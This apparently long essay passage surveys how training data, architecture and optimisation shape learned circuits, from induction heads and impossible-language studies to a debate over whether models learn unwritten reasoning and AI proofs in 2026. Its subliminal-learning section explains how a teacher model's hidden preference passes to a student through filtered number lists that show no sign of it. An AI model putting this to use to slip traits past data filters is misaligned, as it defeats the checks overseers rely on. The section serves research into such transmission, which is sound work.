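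The circuit also needs two abilities from the architecture. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without MLPs. The first layer needs only information about relative position, and the second needs only a way to compare tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to induction heads that match several tokens in a row.

### When the same data leads to different rules

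Even with a suitable architecture, a network may learn different rules from the same kind of data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used Chomsky's example of forming questions. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which give the same question whether the leftmost auxiliary verb or the main one is moved to the front. They then tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question.

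The models were also trained to copy statements without turning them into questions. The researchers varied only these statements and trained 50 models on each version. Most models learned the correct rule when every copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but none of the 50 did when no copied statement had one. Every model got 100% on questions like those in its training data, so that score couldn't show which rule it had learned.

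Qin and colleagues suggest that these interrupted sentences force a network to track which verb belongs to which subject. A network that already does this for copying can use the same information to form questions. The question examples fit both rules equally well, so the deciding evidence came from the copying task.

When the training data mixed the two sentence types, the outcome depended on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In some runs, accuracy on the deciding questions swung up and down throughout training. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, and some mixtures produced runs of both kinds. Adding 1% of uninterrupted statements to data that otherwise favoured the correct rule made the model noticeably less likely to learn that rule.

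The number of different grammatical structures in the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than about five, models memorised those structures and didn't apply either rule to new ones. With about five to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, models reliably learned a general rule.

The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the examples, so these experiments can't show which of the two determined a run's outcome. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work on fine-tuning that found both contributed about equally to differences on new data. They also used a vocabulary of only 72 words, so their thresholds may not apply to ordinary text.

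### Numbers that pass on a love of cats

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a stranger case in which the effect of data depended on the learner. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
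3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) later trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The one built on Meta's Llama model named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

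A simpler version used handwritten digits. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise digits using ten outputs, then trained a student to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student recognised over 50% of digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) found that a student could learn to recognise digits even when its training images were pure noise, as long as it had the teacher's initial weights.

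A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Suppose both networks start with weights $\theta_0$, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Comparing this movement with the teacher's gives

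$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. A student with different initial weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Does the student need the same start?

Later experiments show that a shared starting point usually helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia whose initial weights and training data order could each match or differ. They trained many students on number sequences and compared them with control students taught by an unbiased teacher.

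| What the teacher's and student's original models shared | Students that chose the animal more than every control did | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In OLMo models, sharing initial weights helped no more than sharing training text. The median gain in the probability of naming the chosen animal was 9.6 percentage points for the same model, 2.1 with only the initial weights in common and 3.4 with only the text in common. The "starting point" is therefore a set of random weights for the digit networks, but for a language model it is a finished model that earlier data has already shaped.

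The effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of this addition. A Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and nearly disappeared when the student answered without the standard introductory prompt it had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

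They also tested which feature of the numbers carried the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies. These scrambled lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Part of the signal is therefore how often each number comes first, which anyone could measure, but the connection between those frequencies and an animal comes from the networks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student must share the structures that link a preference to a change in the numbers.

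The content of a dataset therefore depends on the learner more than epiplexity implies. Epiplexity depends on how much computation a learner has, but two networks with the same architecture and amount of computation can learn different things from one list of numbers. A person reading the list would find nothing about cats in it. This matters less for most text, because nearly any capable learner can benefit from regularities such as repeated names. Subliminal learning also mostly involves narrow preferences. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the students became worse at predicting text.

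### Which languages are easy for a transformer?

Researchers can study a transformer's own learning biases by rearranging a dataset without removing information. Linguists such as Chomsky have argued that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human community could use, as easily as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English.

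| Alteration | What happens to each sentence |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Its tokens appear in a new random order every time |
| Fixed shuffle | Its tokens appear in an order that depends only on its length |
| Local shuffle | Tokens change places only within small groups |
| Reversal | All or part of it runs backwards |
| Hop | A marker for singular or plural comes four words or tokens after the verb |

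A random shuffle makes text harder for any learner to predict because it adds randomness. Eight different tokens can appear in 40,320 orders, so shuffling them can add up to 15.3 bits. The fixed shuffle and the reversal can be undone, so an ideal predictor with unlimited computation would predict the resulting text about as well as English. If a transformer predicts it less well than English, the difference comes from the transformer.

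Ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled languages. Among those, perplexity was lowest for small local shuffles, followed by larger local shuffles, fixed shuffles of the whole sentence, and finally random shuffles. Reversed sentences were only a little harder than their control, and the differences for the hop languages were very small. Kallini and colleagues suggest that transformers have a bias toward information locality, meaning that the words that help predict each other are close together.

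They also swapped activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects in the models trained on the hop languages, and found that all the models carried the subject's number forward in much the same way. The model with the marker directly after the verb learned to do this earlier than the models trained on strange rules.

Later studies differ on how general the preference is. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 languages. GPT-2 learned each real language better than its altered versions, except that it learned a slightly shuffled Italian about as well as real Italian. But some altered versions of English were easier for it to learn than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) made 54 comparisons in nine languages, and the real language was easier in only 28, about what chance would produce.

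The choice of alterations may explain some of the disagreement. One of Ziv and colleagues' alterations only swapped the first and third tokens of a sentence, which leaves most of it intact. They also counted small and large differences equally. When they swapped neighbouring tokens throughout a sentence, the real language was easier in eight of nine cases. They used a different tokenizer and training schedule, which they acknowledge could have affected the results.

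Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found that a fixed shuffle raised perplexity less in larger models: 58% for GPT-2, 37% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and 17% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. However, the larger models had learned ordinary language before training on the shuffled text. They may have learned to undo the shuffle, which is easier than learning a shuffled language from scratch.

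Critics of the original study draw a different conclusion. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the differences could reflect how complex the altered languages are to compute, rather than anything specific to language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) treats every case of a model learning an impossible language as evidence against the idea that models learn as people do. Several of the original researchers reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a preference for locality can help with many tasks besides language. They add that people in one experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

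Whether these preferences resemble human ones matters little for explaining where circuits come from. The transformer and the way it trains produce a bias towards nearby information, and that bias is enough to affect which regularities the network learns first.

### Sorting the contributions to the induction circuit

The induction circuit is the best case for separating these influences, because researchers have changed several of them and looked for the circuit afterwards.

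| Source | What it contributes | What happens when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Repeated tokens with reliable continuations, at varied distances | English produced the circuit, but matching brackets did not |
| Architecture | Two attention layers, information about position and a way to compare tokens | Plain one-layer models did not form the circuit |
| Initial weights | Small differences between heads that training can enlarge | Separately trained models formed the circuit in different heads |
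| Optimiser | A path of small improvements from random weights to the circuit | Larger batches produced the circuit after fewer updates but more tokens |

The first two rows rest on direct comparisons, while the last two rest partly on inferences from how gradient descent works. If two heads in the same layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and never specialise, so a random start has to make them different. The random start doesn't determine where the circuit forms, however, since induction heads formed in different places in Fittschen and colleagues' three runs from the same initial transformer body. The batch-size results show that the training procedure affects when the circuit forms, but they don't show whether a very different optimiser would produce it.

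How much of the circuit comes from the learner rather than the data also varies. Olsson and colleagues' key-blending change built the first half of the circuit into the architecture, and Fittschen and colleagues' hand-built version put nearly all of it in the initial weights.

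## Can a model learn thinking that nobody wrote down?

Induction heads and agreement circuits help predict patterns in written text, such as a repeated name or the verb form that matches a subject. But much human thinking is never written down. A mathematician may try dozens of ideas and publish only the one that worked, and some work is never published. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a mathematician's best theorem, which exists only as an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk. A model trained on published mathematics might therefore learn what a proof looks like without learning how to find one.

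### The false starts missing from text

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated how soon AI might surpass people at nearly everything. Demski expected this much sooner than Benson-Tilsen did. Much of their disagreement was about whether training data contains enough evidence of the core algorithms behind human intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a model doesn't learn thinking that nobody wrote down. Solving a hard problem involves many small failed ideas, brief combinations that the thinker drops, and habits that rule out a bad line of thought before it gets far. Mathematicians usually leave all this out or tidy it up afterwards. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but Benson-Tilsen considers them rare exceptions. Introspection also misses some of what the brain does, such as how fast it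 reabsorbs serotonin. The text therefore jumps from one success to the next, and in Benson-Tilsen's words, "the discovery process isn't trained".

This objection disputes the first premise of the argument for learning from data, that the data contains a regularity which the element helps to predict. But a step can affect the loss even if the text leaves it out. In the murder mystery example, the clues help to predict the culprit's name even if the author never reasoned from them. A model able to rediscover a proof would predict its next line better than a model that only knew what proofs usually look like. Texts that leave out the false starts don't show a model how to search, but being able to search would still help it somewhat in predicting them.

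Demski replies that the elements of thinking must be "available for selection, and selected for". The learner has to be able to represent them within reach of its training, and the data has to favour them over alternatives. Demski adds that strength in one condition can make up for weakness in the other. The description lengths used to define epiplexity give a rough way to express this. If an element takes $C$ extra bits to describe and saves an average of $s$ bits on each of $n$ lines of text, including it shortens the total description when

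$$n\,s > C.$$

An element that takes a million bits and saves a hundredth of a bit per line needs more than 100 million lines. If the network already has most of the necessary parts, the element might take only 10,000 extra bits, and a million lines would be enough. In these terms, Benson-Tilsen's point is that tidying up a proof makes $s$, the saving per line, very small.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that the inequality doesn't establish whether training can find the element. A very large network could contain a circuit for almost anything, but training doesn't search through every possible circuit and pick the best, so the relevant circuits are the ones a real architecture and training procedure can reach. Demski accepts that both conditions have to hold, and expects near-term systems to meet them through larger models and better training rather than a series of once-in-a-generation insights.

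### Copied concepts and concepts worked out afresh

Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes between working out an idea and copying it. A child learns to think about chairs largely independently and then attaches the word "chair" to a concept it already has. The child worked out the concept even though it wasn't new to the world, whereas on this view a language model mostly copies its ideas.

An earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, similarly describes the concepts a model learns from text as partial and mostly "in the data". The model can combine them in new ways, but it can't rework them to fit an unfamiliar situation as a person would. The essay also warns against judging a model's understanding from its sentences. A person who talks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can usually recognise its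 structures in new places, but a model may produce the same sentences without that ability.

The two researchers agree on more than their tone suggests. In 2025 both thought language models did poorly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than people do. They also thought a person who knew everything a model knew could do much more with it. Demski accepts a version of the claim that a model's concepts are mostly in the data and doesn't expect a larger model to predict authors by simulating their brains.

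They disagree about the reason for these weaknesses. Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. Some transformers reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the text. Demski takes this as a sign that transformers don't inherently need as much data as they usually get. Benson-Tilsen replies that a model at that level is still much worse than current ones, so the challenge hasn't shown that a modern model could learn from so little data.

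Demski also describes how changes in training could raise the limit on what a model learns. A model trained only to predict human text can at best do what people have written a lot about. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as a better answer. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks raises it to whatever a program can test, and a program can easily check some answers that no person could have found. Demski predicted that models trained to prove theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions in their written reasoning to keep improving.

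### Connecting the Dots

The dialogue returns several times to an experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, where Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that no single training document stated. In one of their five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the model could say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions that depended on this. The questions included no distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

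In another task, the training documents showed inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. If a function turned 4 into 14 and 10 into 32, for example, the rule might be $3x + 2$. The fine-tuned models could often write down a definition of the function, and sometimes compute its inverse. After training on the results of individual coin flips, they could also say whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated rules.

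Demski sees this experiment as evidence that models are "a little bit creative", because the function's definition wasn't in the training data and the model had to infer it. Benson-Tilsen says the experiment shows a model attaching a new name to mental elements it already had, which leaves out the important part of learning a concept. Demski worries that people who make this kind of objection keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

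Benson-Tilsen's reading fits the details of these two tasks better. The models had learned about Paris, multiplication and addition long before the experiment, so they had to identify the right combination rather than develop a new kind of concept. Another task comes closer to testing the difference. Its documents came from a mixture of unnamed functions, so the models had no label to connect to a known rule. They did worse than with named functions but better than the baseline.

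The experiment does show that a model can do more than repeat statements from its training text. The distances, spread across many documents, implied the city's identity, and fine-tuning enabled the model to state it. Fodor would have said that the answer was within the model's reach from the start, which is true of any learner.

### Adding the unstated steps to the text

If finished text leaves out useful thinking, putting some of it back should help a model to learn. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They treat a passage of text $x$ as the visible result of a hidden thought $z$, which might contain background knowledge or the steps between two lines of a solution. The probability of the text is then a sum over possible thoughts:

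$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

In their first experiments, the researchers had a stronger language model read mathematical web pages and write out thoughts that could have led to each passage. They then continued training a model with about a billion weights on the pages together with these thoughts. It solved 25.4% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text without the thoughts.

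They also had the small model generate thoughts for its own training. For each passage, it proposed several candidates from a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and the researchers chose among them with weights

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to propose thoughts A and B, and assigns them equal probability before it sees the passage. If the passage has a probability of 0.2 after A and 0.05 after B, A gets four times the weight, and the procedure picks A 80% of the time. Training on the chosen thoughts gives a slightly better model, which proposes better thoughts for the next round. Performance improved for at least three rounds, and using more candidates increased the gains.

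Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The large difference in scores supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that ordinary text omits things a learner needs. But language models, not mathematicians, filled in the missing steps, and the second method selected those steps by how well they predicted the text that people had written. The data therefore contained enough evidence to choose between better and worse guesses about its unstated steps.

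These guesses may differ from how the author actually thought, because many searches can end in the same proof, and the proof may not show which one the author followed. The method is probably best at restoring the short steps that a textbook writer skips because readers can fill them in. A month of failed approaches is much harder to reconstruct, and MATH doesn't test whether a model can do research.

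### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Another way to investigate the dispute is to look for habits of thought in a base model, which has trained on text but not yet on solving problems. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with "thinking models", which were trained further to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It concludes that base models can already reason, and that the further training teaches them when to do so.

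The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder on the thinking models' activations to sort sentences from the models' reasoning into a small number of types. Each type corresponds to a reasoning move, such as checking an earlier step. For each type, they found a steering vector, a direction that makes a base model write that kind of sentence when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution while they added the vector for whichever move the thinking model's activations indicated should come next.

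On two sets of mathematics problems, the hybrid closed as much as 91% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model. For example, if the base model solved 50% of the problems and the thinking model 90%, a hybrid that closed 91% of the gap would solve about 86%. The researchers changed none of the base model's weights and steered only about 12% of its tokens.

A base model therefore has many of the mental moves before anyone trains it to solve problems. Some text shows people's thinking, such as forum posts where people correct themselves and worked solutions written by teachers. The model may have learned from such text some of the small moves that Benson-Tilsen considers missing. Recent web text may also include reasoning written by other models, which makes it harder to tell how much the model learned from people.

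But the base model couldn't choose when to make each move. The thinking model did that, and good timing is a large part of solving a hard problem. Benson-Tilsen's list of missing elements included the small habits that lead a thinker to abandon one idea and try another, which are mostly about timing. The 91% is also the best result across several pairs of models, on problems much easier than research. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning often makes existing solutions more likely, but it doesn't show that the models learned from text how to run a long search.

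### A prediction about mathematical concepts

Demski asked for concrete predictions. One of Benson-Tilsen's predictions was that, over the next few years, language models probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting and relevant as those invented by human mathematicians.

Two later exchanges under the dialogue make clear that proving theorems wasn't the test. One reader brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic check scores them, and the best versions survive. It had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen thought such gains mostly came from working through algebra, and Demski wasn't surprised by them either. Benson-Tilsen wrote that producing mathematical concepts independently would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

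Early in 2026, another reader asked whether AI solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind. Benson-Tilsen replied "Very little / hard to evaluate", and added that it would be surprising if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and using them in further theory. Even that might not settle the question, because it might be possible to find some new concepts without much general intelligence.

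### What the models proved in 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used known tools in an apparently new setting. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said it hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true.

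On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%, so most of the results aren't simply a computer finding an exception.

Some of these proofs clearly recombine published ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The trick and both papers appeared in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as different as could be. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". Although the trick had been published, apparently nobody had written down that it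 would work on those problems.

Other results go further, including one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular properties, though the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release cite the result, and a separate follow-up appeared within days.

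The clearest case of a new construction is a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for doing so would also give efficient solutions to a whole class of famously difficult problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a certificate that a computer can check, and quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a test can detect errors from a few symbols. Moshkovitz found that the model had used "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction instead of either of the two familiar codes.

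*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines for the proof checker Lean. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and reports that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of them within a few months.

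In 2025 both sides of the dialogue agreed that models did poorly on novel problems. These results show that this is no longer true of the best models in mathematics. The narrower prediction about concepts is harder to judge. The new code is a mathematical object that nobody had written down, and a leading expert considers it new, but Benson-Tilsen asked for many such concepts, and for mathematicians to find them interesting. On 7 October Aaronson wrote that people understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof might exist, based on a known code. In an update two days later, Aaronson wrote that he expected mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas once they understood them.

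A stronger case may come from number theory. In early December 2026, Alpöge announced solutions to many of its major problems and described the key discovery as "the right definition" (quoted in Woit 2026, *The Singularity*). Finding definitions is close to what Benson-Tilsen meant by inventing concepts. Bessis gives a human example, a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once the preliminary ideas were right. But Woit couldn't find Alpöge's definition in the announcement, so other mathematicians couldn't yet judge it or build on it. If they adopt it, Benson-Tilsen's prediction will look wrong even on a strict reading.

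### Why the proofs don't show that text was enough

Benson-Tilsen could be right about what text contains but wrong about what models can do. OpenAI described its May model as a reasoning model, and these models usually train with reinforcement learning as well as text. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, many of which fail, so it gets practice with false starts that no person wrote down.

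This doesn't make the text unimportant. A check that only passes or fails an attempt provides very little information. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, each result carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, this comes to about 0.011 bits, so 1,000 attempts provide about 11 bits, roughly enough to identify the one that worked. The check can't tell the model what to write. The model has to produce a correct attempt first, using parts that it learned mostly from text. The experiments on composing skills suggest the same division of labour, since reinforcement learning helped most when a model could already do the individual steps.

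A proof also isn't "in the data" just because it follows from facts in the data. Demski imagined a model that could reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from what people already know. A reader pointed out that the closure of the usual axioms of set theory would include every theorem they can prove, and Demski agreed that the idea needed a limit on computation. Any textbook that prints those axioms, which fit on a single page, implies the Unique Games proof in this sense. The model still had to acquire a way of finding the proof in a feasible amount of time.

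A direct test would take two copies of a model trained on human text and train one of them further with reinforcement learning. Both would then get the same limited number of attempts at a set of open problems, and a proof checker would identify the successes. The limit is needed because even a program that writes random proofs would eventually succeed. If the text-only copy solved nearly as many problems as the other, the text must have supplied most of the ability to search. If it solved almost none, reinforcement learning must have supplied something that the text didn't, or at least made what the text supplied usable.

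The October release helps little with this. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of its proofs come with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, outsiders can read the finished proof but not the search behind it. A model trained on those papers would therefore face the same gap that Benson-Tilsen described in human mathematics.
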